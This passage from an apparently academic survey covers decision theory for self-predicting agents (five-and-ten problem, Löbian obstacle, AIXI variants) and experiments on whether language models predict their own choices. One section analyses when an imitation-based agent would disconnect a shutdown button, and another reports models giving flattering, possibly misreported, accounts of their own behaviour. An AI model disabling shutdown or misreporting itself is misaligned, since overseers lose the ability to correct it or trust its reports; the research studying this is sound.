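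In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein identifies a kind of agent that needs none of these precautions. It takes any action that it can prove reaches a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7, without comparing its actions. It has to prove "if I take this action, I get at least $7", and the "if" part is true of whatever action it actually takes. But it has no reason to look for anything better than $7. If it instead has a default action and switches only to something provably better, it has to work out what the default would have yielded, and the five-and-ten problem returns.

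### Does this vindicate Levi?

Successful limits on proof search, playing chicken and random exploration all stop an agent from being certain what it will do before it acts. The agent therefore satisfies Levi's weak thesis, that a deciding agent must regard each option as a serious possibility. But Levi's reason for the thesis was that an agent certain of its act has nothing left to decide. The agent in the five-and-ten problem still runs its decision rule, and its act depends on the result, but it can't properly work out what the other option is worth.

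People don't seem to have this difficulty. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. Even in that strange scenario, she can see that she would end up with less money. So an agent can be certain of its act and still choose well, provided it doesn't interpret "if I did otherwise" as a logical conditional or a conditional probability.

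Causal decision theory offers another reading. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent has a model of what causes what. To evaluate an act, it cuts the links between the act and its causes, sets the act to the option being evaluated, and traces the effects. Setting the act to "take the ten" gives 10 even if the agent is certain it will take the five. Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has explained how to pick out "the act" in a realistic model, where it consists of the behavior of many transistors. They also think the method gives the wrong answer in cases like Newcomb's problem, though causal decision theorists won't accept that objection.

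The five-and-ten problem therefore supports the weak thesis only for agents that evaluate their options in certain ways. It does not support the strong thesis, because an agent that plays chicken cannot prove what it will do but can still be 99% confident about it.

### Trusting a later self

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to rely on what it will do later. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares study an agent with a safe default action, which it abandons only for something it can prove is at least as good. Suppose the agent is considering whether to leave tomorrow's decision to an exact copy of itself, which will follow the same rule. A human engineer would probably approve, because the copy won't abandon its default without a proof that the alternative is at least as good.

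To use this argument, the agent must accept that if the copy proves an action is at least as good as the default, then it really is. Because the copy uses the same formal system, this is an instance of □P → P, which says that if the system can prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this implication only if it can already prove P. An agent that trusted its copy about every action could therefore prove that every action is at least as good as the default, including disastrous ones. An agent whose system proves only truths can't trust its copy this way, so it can't use the engineer's argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

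Adding the missing trust as an axiom would make the system inconsistent. Trusting all its own proofs includes trusting that it never proves 0 = 1, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a system with such an axiom about itself is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also give an example of what goes wrong that needs almost no logic. An agent wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, next time it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way, the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

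This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory, without the extra axiom, avoids it because the obstacle that stops the agent from trusting its later self also stops it from justifying waiting, so it presses the button. Any way around that obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

One partial solution is for the agent to start with a strong formal system and hand over to a successor with a slightly weaker one, which the stronger system can prove sound. An agent that starts seven levels above ordinary set theory can justify only seven rewrites this way. Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of systems that allows unlimited rewrites. But each system can prove the next one right only about certain claims, such as that the AI does not destroy the world within any given number of steps.

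The obstacle matters for one of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility, that an agent should build new agents only if they are corrigible too. Suppose the agent requires a proof that a new agent is corrigible, and the new agent makes its decisions by proof in a system as strong as the first agent's. The first agent might then be unable to approve the new one, even if the new one would be perfectly obedient.

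### Agents that don't use proofs

Today's AI agents don't choose by proving theorems about their own code, and Demski and Garrabrant say they are not worried that future machines will get stuck on the five-and-ten problem. They think the problem exposes a gap in the theory of choice, since nobody can say in general what it means for a deterministic program to "have taken" another option. Standard probability theory has the same gap. It requires an ideal reasoner to be certain of every logical truth. If that reasoner is a deterministic program that knows its own code and inputs, it must therefore be certain of what it will do.

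One part of the problem also affects agents that learn from experience. If an agent wrongly believes that an action is bad, it avoids the action and never gets the feedback that would correct the belief. This is milder than a spurious proof, because avoiding the action doesn't make the belief true, and a single trial could refute it.

The procrastination paradox seems to affect other kinds of agents too, since it depends only on an agent trusting its later reasoning too much. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system designed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle, runs into almost the same paradox.

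The Löbian obstacle itself looks more closely tied to proof. The derivation of Löb's theorem assumes that whenever a system can prove something, it can also prove that it can prove it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem can't be derived for them. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. In their most realistic version, the agent knows which decision rule it will use later, but not which action the rule will select.

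This kind of self-prediction is attractive because an agent that could already work out all its later decisions would not need to make them later. But the result rests on strong assumptions. One is that the agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as it would expect if it had already identified the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

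## Can an agent choose well while holding a forecast of its own actions?

One can let an agent forecast its own actions as it forecasts anything else, rather than keep it from being certain what it will do. One then has to explain how it can still choose among those actions. Jeffrey's decision theory made such forecasts possible by treating acts as ordinary propositions.

### Acts as propositions

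In Leonard Savage's decision theory, which many economists use, an agent has credences about the state of the world and preferences among acts, but no credences about which act it will choose. Any rule that assigns consequences to states counts as an act, so the agent must rank even an act that leads to nuclear war if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. Jeffrey thought nobody could take such an act seriously as an option without first revising their beliefs about what causes wars.

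Jeffrey's agent considers only propositions, and it gives each one a credence and a desirability. "I order red" is a proposition just as "it will rain" is. A proposition's desirability is its value as news, which the agent calculates with the formula from the exam example. Herrmann, for instance, would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars next week than have fine weather. But he would rather learn "there will be a nuclear war or fine weather" than "there will be a nuclear war or I will receive a billion dollars", because the second is very unlikely to be true unless there is a war.

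The theory doesn't specify which propositions are the agent's options. Jeffrey described an act as a proposition the agent can make true if he pleases, but whoever applies the theory has to list the acts. Herrmann tries to recover that list from the agent's own credences and desirabilities.

### When credence follows desirability

He proposes that an agent takes itself to control a matter if learning that an option is better makes the agent more confident that it will take that option. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the kitchen will run out of lamb and serve the diner fish instead. When that happens, the waiter remembers to warn her half the time. Red wine is worth 10 to her with lamb and 2 with fish, and white is worth 6 with either.

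If he warns her, she will order white. If he says nothing, the chance of lamb is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so red is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and she will order red. The chance of a warning is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so before the waiter arrives, her credence is 0.2 that she will order white and 0.8 that she will order red.

To state the condition exactly, let L(*E*) be the event that the agent learns *E* before acting, where *E* can be trivial if the agent learns nothing. A set of options shows strong desirability tracking if, for each option *A*, there is some *E* that the agent might learn such that:

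- given *E*, *A* is more desirable than any other option
- P(*A* given L(*E*)) = 1

In addition, any information the agent might learn that makes an option best must also make that option certain. The diner meets this condition because a warning makes white both better and certain, and silence does the same for red.

The weak version covers agents with only partial control. Suppose the waiter brings the wrong wine 10% of the time. The second requirement then becomes P(*A* given L(*E*)) > P(*A* given *E*), which means the best option must be more likely if the agent learns *E* than if *E* is merely true. If the diner learns that the lamb has run out, she will drink white with probability 0.9. If it has run out and she has an even chance of knowing, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The comparison excludes a restaurant that serves white with fish whatever its customers know, because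 warning the diner there wouldn't change what she drinks. When there are more than two options, Herrmann also requires that learning *E* doesn't raise the probability of any other option.

### A truce between the two sides

Herrmann thinks this makes each side of the crowding-out dispute partly right. As long as the diner might still hear a warning, her credences in her options are between 0 and 1, as Hájek and Joyce say they can be. Once she has taken everything into account, at what Levi called the "Moment of Truth", her credence in the best option is 1. Herrmann agrees with Levi that she then has nothing left to choose.

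The drawback is that she never knows everything relevant while she could still do otherwise. Herrmann accepts this. When someone tells a friend that she should have made a different move in a board game, Herrmann takes the remark as advice for similar positions in future. Levi would have called someone with this limitation a rational automaton rather than a rational agent, and Herrmann suggests that we may have to accept this if we see ourselves as part of nature.

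Ties are awkward for this account. It requires the best option to be strictly better than the others, so an agent doesn't control which of two equally good options it takes. On this view, Hájek's diner, who tosses a coin between two equally good wines, isn't choosing between them.

Herrmann leaves open whether his condition is enough for control or only necessary, but a variation on his example suggests it isn't enough. If a sommelier overhears the waiter and pours white after a warning and red otherwise, the diner's credences are the same as before and follow desirability just as closely, but she chooses nothing. Herrmann considers replacing the conditional probabilities with causal ones, which measure what an event would bring about. That might not help here, because the warning causes the sommelier to pour white.

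The account also doesn't yet cover a diner who knows all the facts but is still working out which wine she prefers. Herrmann says that an agent can learn from calculations in its head as well as from a waiter, but he models ideally rational agents, which already know every logical truth and so have nothing to learn from calculation.

### AIXI and its self-predicting variant

Herrmann's diner already knows how likely each menu is and what would follow from each order. Other researchers have studied agents that must learn this from experience.

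The best-known ideal of a learning agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, where an environment is a rule that takes the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward. An environment whose shortest description is *K* bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2^−*K*, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI updates these weights as it observes more, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward over an unlimited future.

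AIXI has no credences about its own actions, which fits Spohn's view that a decision-maker should have none. It treats its actions as coming from outside the world it is learning about. This causes trouble when the world contains other agents like AIXI. No program can compute what AIXI does, so an environment containing another AIXI isn't among its hypotheses, and it may never learn to predict that environment.

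In 2023 Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which has a second set of hypotheses, about its own policy, the rule that determines what it does after any history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains how Self-AIXI chooses. For each action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

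Self-AIXI uses a forecast of its own actions in place of AIXI's endless planning. Suppose it begins by predicting that it will play a game badly. It chooses the best move on that assumption, so it plays one move better than it forecast. By observing its own play, it learns to predict an agent that looks one move ahead. Choosing the best move given this new forecast amounts to looking two moves ahead. Catt and colleagues proved that, under further assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's.

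Self-AIXI's predictions of its later actions help it rank its present options, but its credence about its present move does not affect the ranking. This use of self-prediction is therefore compatible with the crowding-out thesis.

### Putting the agent inside the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so its own actions tell it nothing about anything else. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" have hypotheses about universes, where a universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to what it observes. When the agent acts, it updates on the action:

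new weight of a universe = old weight × (probability the universe gave to the action) / (probability the agent gave to the action)

An action can therefore be evidence about other agents. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that its opponent is an exact copy of it, and otherwise thinks that the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Whatever the agent does, the chance that its opponent does the same is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Then:

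- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

It cooperates, and would do so whenever it was more than 50% confident of facing a copy.

An agent that starts out less confident that it is playing a copy of itself can gain confidence through repeated play. Suppose two copies each begin 30% confident, care only about the current round, and think that half of all unrelated players would defect in the first round and 40% would defect in both of the first two. Both defect in the first round. Because matching moves are evidence that they are copies, each agent's confidence rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46. After they both defect again, it rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52, and they cooperate from then on. But if they had thought that at least half of unrelated players would defect forever, their confidence would never have passed 0.46, and they would have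 kept defecting.

An agent's starting beliefs therefore matter a lot. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours universes that contain copies of the agent, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that if an agent's starting beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent, it behaves just like an agent that is not part of its environment.

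To cooperate in this way, the agent must use evidential decision theory as well as forecast its own actions. Under causal decision theory, it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows cooperation, so the cooperation is hardly independent support for the rule. Their other reason is that today's AI models estimate which things tend to occur together, as the evidential rule requires, but can't easily estimate the effects of an intervention.

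### A grain of truth

An agent can't learn the truth if it has ruled out the truth from the start. Its beliefs have a "grain of truth" if they give the true universe positive weight. In that case, its predictions, including those about its own actions, converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each choose the best response to their beliefs about the other. If agent 1's list of policies that agent 2 might follow omits the actual one, we can add it. But this may change agent 1's behaviour, so that agent 2's list now lacks agent 1's new policy. Adding that policy may change agent 2's behaviour in turn. The lists need to be a fixed point, which means they already contain the policies of agents that reason with them.

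Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, make this possible. Like the oracle used for playing chicken, a reflective oracle answers questions that no ordinary program can. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", and the program may consult the same oracle.

That makes possible the trick that Bob played on his prediction machine. A program could query the oracle on whether it has a more than 50% chance of outputting 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may randomize its answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. If it returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

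Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. No computer can run one exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that a program could approximate some of them by revising its answers forever. Meulemans and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class of universes that includes every computable one and those containing their own agents. They also construct an alternative oracle closer to how AIXI makes predictions, but it requires every agent to start with the same beliefs and limits how far ahead each can plan.

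### Accurate forecasts and bad choices

An agent can predict itself perfectly and still choose badly. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium" in repeated games where the players know the payoffs and see each other's moves. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match what happens. If the agents also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which they all judge untried actions by a common standard.

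The guarantee is much weaker when agents have to learn what their actions are worth. Any set of deterministic policies, however poor, is a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, a diner who is wrongly convinced that white wine would poison her orders red every night, predicts this correctly, and never finds out that the white is safe.

The proof that Self-AIXI comes to plan as well as AIXI assumes, roughly, that departing from its predicted behaviour won't leave much more room for improvement than following it would. Meulemans and colleagues show that this assumption fails for agents that weight universes by simplicity, as AIXI weights environments, but that it isn't needed if the agent plans increasingly far ahead over time.

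### Actions the agent won't take

An evidential agent still can't evaluate an action to which it gives probability zero, because Jeffrey's formula then yields 0/0. Herrmann answers that such an action isn't an option. Meulemans and colleagues instead require a "grain of uncertainty", under which the agent gives every possible history some positive probability. The agent can meet this requirement by including, among the universes it considers possible, one in which everything happens at random. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that expects to take the $5 could then still evaluate taking the $10.

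This ensures that the question has an answer, but the answer may be poor. Suppose the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged it starts with equal weights on two universes. In one, it moves at random. In the other, it goes left unless a cosmic ray hits it, which happens with a one-in-a-billion chance at each step. Every left turn halves the relative weight of the random universe. After 40 left turns, a right turn would be about 2,200 times more likely to come from damage than from a random move. The agent would again conclude that going right is a terrible idea.

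An agent that learns forever may also become completely certain of its actions in the limit. To assign values to the actions it is certain it won't take, Meulemans and colleagues use a sequence of less certain beliefs that approach the final ones, and take the limit of the resulting value estimates. But different sequences can give different answers. Suppose two copies of an agent always cooperate, which yields 2 for each. If the beliefs in the sequence put the small remaining probability on both copies defecting, then defecting implies that the other copy defects too and yields only 1, so the agent should cooperate. If they put it on the agent defecting alone, defecting yields 3, so the agent should defect.

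Both series end in certainty that both players cooperate, so the agent can never learn from observation which one to use. When Meulemans and colleagues need a common standard, they assume nature or a designer supplies one. They can precisely represent the consequences of an action the agent is certain not to take, but the theory of prediction alone doesn't determine what those consequences are.

### Acting by predicting someone else

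Some agents avoid this problem because they don't compare options. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, a blog post, describes agents that predict what another agent would do and then do it. For example, a model that has learned to predict grandmasters' chess moves can play chess by making the moves it predicts. A decision transformer is a model of this kind that also learns from the final score in each recorded game. If its user requests a high score, it predicts the moves of a player who goes on to get one. Language models similarly start out by learning to predict text in which people describe what they do.

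By Bayes' theorem, the model's prediction depends on two things:

P(action given outcome) is proportional to P(outcome given action) × P(action)

An agent that maximizes its score chooses actions based only on the first factor. The second factor makes a predictive agent unlikely to take an action that was rare in its training data, even if that action would help.

The post applies this to a game in which a supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a shutdown button, which ends the game and reduces the player's score to zero. The player can disconnect the button at no cost, and a score-maximizer would always disconnect it. But suppose only 1% of the players in the training data disconnected it, and half of all players who weren't shut down got a high score. When asked for a high score, the model will disconnect the button with probability (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.495), which is still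 about 1%.

Commenters on the post pointed out that this depends on shutdown making little difference to the score. The table uses invented numbers. It holds the share of players who disconnect the button at 1% and varies how much leaving it connected would lower their scores.

| | Chance of the requested score with the button connected | Chance with it disconnected | Chance that the model disconnects it |
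|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk of shutdown per game | 0.495 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1% risk at each of 500 steps | 0.0033 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Score almost out of reach with the button connected | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 98% |

The last row matters most in practice, because people will probably ask AI agents for results that nobody has achieved. The post's author replied that a model may still avoid an action it has rarely seen, and that how models behave when asked for unprecedented scores is partly an empirical question. Those points are fair, but a model that predicted well in these cases would disconnect the button.

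Another commenter asked what would happen if developers repeatedly trained new models on the most successful games of the previous ones. In the original game, each round would multiply the odds of disconnecting the button by 0.5/0.495, or about 1.01. Half the players would disconnect it after about 457 rounds, and nothing would lower the odds along the way. The author also concedes that the result depends entirely on the training data and would probably fail if the supervisor needed two actions in a row to shut the player down.

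Even if the argument works, it covers only part of corrigibility. The agent leaves the button alone because the players it imitates did. If they had never repaired a broken button or warned anyone about it, the agent probably wouldn't either.

A model that predicts a successful agent can also choose badly. In an example from the discussion, a player can take 1 point or accept a 1% chance of 10 points. The gamble is worth 0.1 points on average, but a model asked for 10 points will accept it, because every player who got 10 points took the gamble. A chess model might likewise copy a grandmaster's sacrifice without being able to find the later moves that justify it. To choose well, it would need to predict its own later moves instead of the grandmaster's.

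*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related weakness of agents built from language models. A model that learns from records of people's actions sees few of the situations that its own mistakes will lead to, so one error makes the next more likely. Developers reduce the problem by training the model further on the results of its own actions. But this training often rewards success directly, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and the post's author agrees that ordinary reinforcement learning would teach a player to disconnect the button. Training that makes such an agent better at its task can therefore also weaken its reason for leaving the button alone.

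## How well do language models predict their own decisions?

Self-AIXI learns to predict itself by observing its own actions, whereas a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. It therefore isn't obvious that a language model would learn anything specific about its own choices. Researchers test this by asking a model what it would do in some situation, then putting it in that situation and comparing its prediction with what it does.

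These experiments measure accuracy, so they can't show whether an agent can coherently have option-credences. A forecast can be accurate even if a deliberating agent ought to set it aside, and Hájek's diner can have coherent but inaccurate credences about what she will order.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

Most later work builds on or disputes an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to predict some property of the answer it would give to that prompt. For example, if a model continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", it should predict that the second character of its response would be "o". They also asked whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two business options. The model had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

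At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained each model further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On kinds of task left out of this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% and Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%.

The models might simply have learned from the examples how they tend to answer. To check, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first:

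| | Accuracy on Llama 70B's answers | Accuracy on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B predicting | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o predicting | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did.

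The self-trained models also gave sensible probabilities about their own answers. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% chance that its second letter will be "a". In one such test, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points after it trained on its own answers. GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was 21.3 points after equivalent training. Llama's improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only its most likely answer, not how likely that answer was.

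To change GPT-4o's behaviour, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new ones.

The models failed to predict details of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also couldn't tell when a user's opinion would sway their answers, and the training didn't reliably improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge.

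### Why might a model predict itself best?

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would answer and then reporting the property it was asked about. This resembles transparency, because the model answers "What would I choose?" by making the choice. It would also explain why models have trouble predicting their own stories, since a model can't compose a whole story internally before giving a one-word answer.

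If this is right, the model has privileged access, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as access to internal information that an observer can't reliably recover from the model's behaviour. Accurate self-reports aren't enough to establish this. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that can tell whether the setting controlling the randomness of its output was high or low, but a different model can tell equally well from the same prompt and output.

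Another explanation is that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested this by asking models whether sentences were grammatical and comparing their answers with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. After accounting for similarity between models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. If this explanation is right, a model similar enough to GPT-4o should predict GPT-4o's behavior almost as well as GPT-4o does.

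A model might also recall facts about itself that it stored during training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise this possibility about an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' features. The models could then report the weights accurately, but they may have remembered them instead of observing how they were choosing. Recall is a poorer explanation of GPT-4o's predictions after its behaviour changed, because stored facts about its old behaviour should have led it to predict its old answers.

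Later tests for privileged access disagree. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) did find evidence of privileged access, using a different test in which outside models predicted a model's behaviour with the help of an explanation. The model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from models seeing their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before answering. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the overall results as mixed, which is fair.

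### Self-modelling and introspection

Privileged access might still not be introspection. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses "introspection" only for a model's access to its own internal states, and prefers "self-modelling" for knowledge of the form "in situation X, I would do Y". Lindsey thinks the evidence shows that language models model themselves better than they model others because they have access to their own learned concepts. But this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing.

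Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate and depends on the state it describes. The model must also not have worked out the state by reading its own output, and it must represent the state *as* a state of its own. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and it says "I am thinking about love." The model may have started an ordinary sentence and then said "love" because of this tendency, without recognising the tendency beforehand.

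Lindsey injected patterns representing concepts, such as text in capitals, into the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues tried similar injections on open models and added trials without injections, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too, so they may have been detecting that something was odd, not that someone had altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

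They also argue that to introspect, a model must both have privileged access and represent facts about its own processing. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large could be very accurate without monitoring itself in this sense. By their standard, Binder and colleagues showed privileged access but not introspection, because a model could pass the test just by simulating its answer.

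An agent planning around its later choices needs self-modelling more than introspection. It has to know whether it will continue or stop, but it doesn't need to observe the internal process that produces that decision.

### Forecasting a deliberation

To plan, an agent must also forecast decisions that it will reach only after thinking. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether language models can do this without being trained to predict themselves. In a simpler task, each model had to predict a particular word of its answer to a question, such as the second or third, before answering.

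The harder task used ethical dilemmas with two options. The researchers combined six kinds of moral conflict, such as loyalty against truth, with five kinds of relationship, five settings and five complications. A model wrote a dilemma for each of the 750 combinations. Three models then estimated how likely they would be to choose each option, and the researchers kept the 196 dilemmas on which the estimates differed most.

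For each dilemma, they collected three sets of probabilities:

- the model's answer after reasoning step by step, averaged over 10 attempts
- its forecast of that answer, averaged over 10 attempts without written reasoning
- its "gut" answer, given immediately and without being asked to forecast anything

The forecasting prompt told the model not to solve the dilemma yet but to predict what its future self would conclude, considering its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model".

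The researchers compared sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. In an invented example, a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning, but its forecast was 0.7 and its immediate answer was 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.026 for the forecast and 0.193 for the immediate answer, so the forecast was a better guide to the model's conclusion.

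Naphade and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-5.2, which they tested with five levels of reasoning effort. Its forecasts were on average much closer to its reasoned answers than its gut answers were. They also scored ten other models on both tasks:

| Model | Predicting a word | Predicting the outcome of a dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58.6% | 68.0% |
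| Qwen3 235B | 56.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% |

The first column is the share of words predicted correctly. The second reflects how close the forecast probabilities were, so 70.3% doesn't mean that Llama predicted about 70% of its decisions correctly. Naphade and colleagues don't explain how they converted the divergences into percentages, so the ranking is more informative than the scores. Across these tasks and two others, models generally estimated their own behaviour better than other models estimated it (p = 0.021).

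The GPT-5.2 result has at least two explanations that don't involve self-knowledge. One is that cautious forecasts can have lower divergence than confident gut answers. If a model's gut answer is 0.99 and its answer after reasoning is 0.6, the gut answer's divergence is 1.18, while a forecast of 0.5 made without any thought would have a divergence of only 0.02. Naphade and colleagues don't report how well a constant forecast of 0.5 would have done.

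The other explanation is that the forecasting prompt made the model deliberate better. In Qwen3-32B, this prompt spread the model's attention more evenly over the text than the gut prompt did. Copying the more even pattern into a gut run reproduced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. The researchers conjecture that more even attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. But then the "forecast" may be a slightly more careful decision, and closer to the final one for that reason. Hieronymi's reader faced the same problem, since someone who predicts her choice by going over the relevant facts may end up making it. A model that foresaw mistakes peculiar to its own long reasoning would be better evidence of self-prediction.

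An earlier result is less encouraging. Lindsey reports that Laine and colleagues gave models scenarios in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked which one they would follow. Every model did only slightly better than chance.

Even perfect scores on the dilemmas wouldn't refute Levi, because the model forecasts its choice before it begins to reason, and Levi allows credences about later choices. Researchers could test the crowding-out thesis more directly by interrupting a model halfway through its reasoning and asking for a forecast. But a defender of the thesis could reply that the model stopped deliberating to answer, just as the guest at breakfast can stop deciding for a moment to consult his habits.

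### Does a model know its own habits?

An agent may also need to know how it tends to behave across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) tested whether models know this about themselves, using nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve models, counting three leading models twice because they were run with and without reasoning. For each exam subject, one set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model then had to predict these rates.

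They scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates and 0 if they are unrelated. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked whether other models' answers about *themselves* predicted the model in question:

| What the models were shown | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
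|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. Its answers matched its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they matched other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also showed each model its measured results from other parts of the same test, and its predictions then had a correlation of 0.19 with its behaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions as an outside analyst, using the same record, the correlation was 0.28.

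The models failed even though there was model-specific behavior to predict. On tests of how agents follow company policies, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. The leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a small improvement.

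Asking a model about itself made its answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. On tests of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about them. Blandfort and Pawar can't fully rule out that some models had more accurate predictions and misreported them.

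These results conflict less with those of Binder and colleagues than they may seem to. A model can simulate its answer to one prompt, but it can't find out how often it gives in to users by simulating a single conversation. Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before training. These results are harder to reconcile with those of Naphade and colleagues, who report a self-advantage without any training, though their tasks concerned particular prompts rather than general habits.

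Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so a model could end up describing how it used to behave. They call this a fixed-point problem. Trainers could measure the new behaviour and train again, but the behaviour would stabilise only if each round changed it less than the one before.

### Would a model stop if it said it would?

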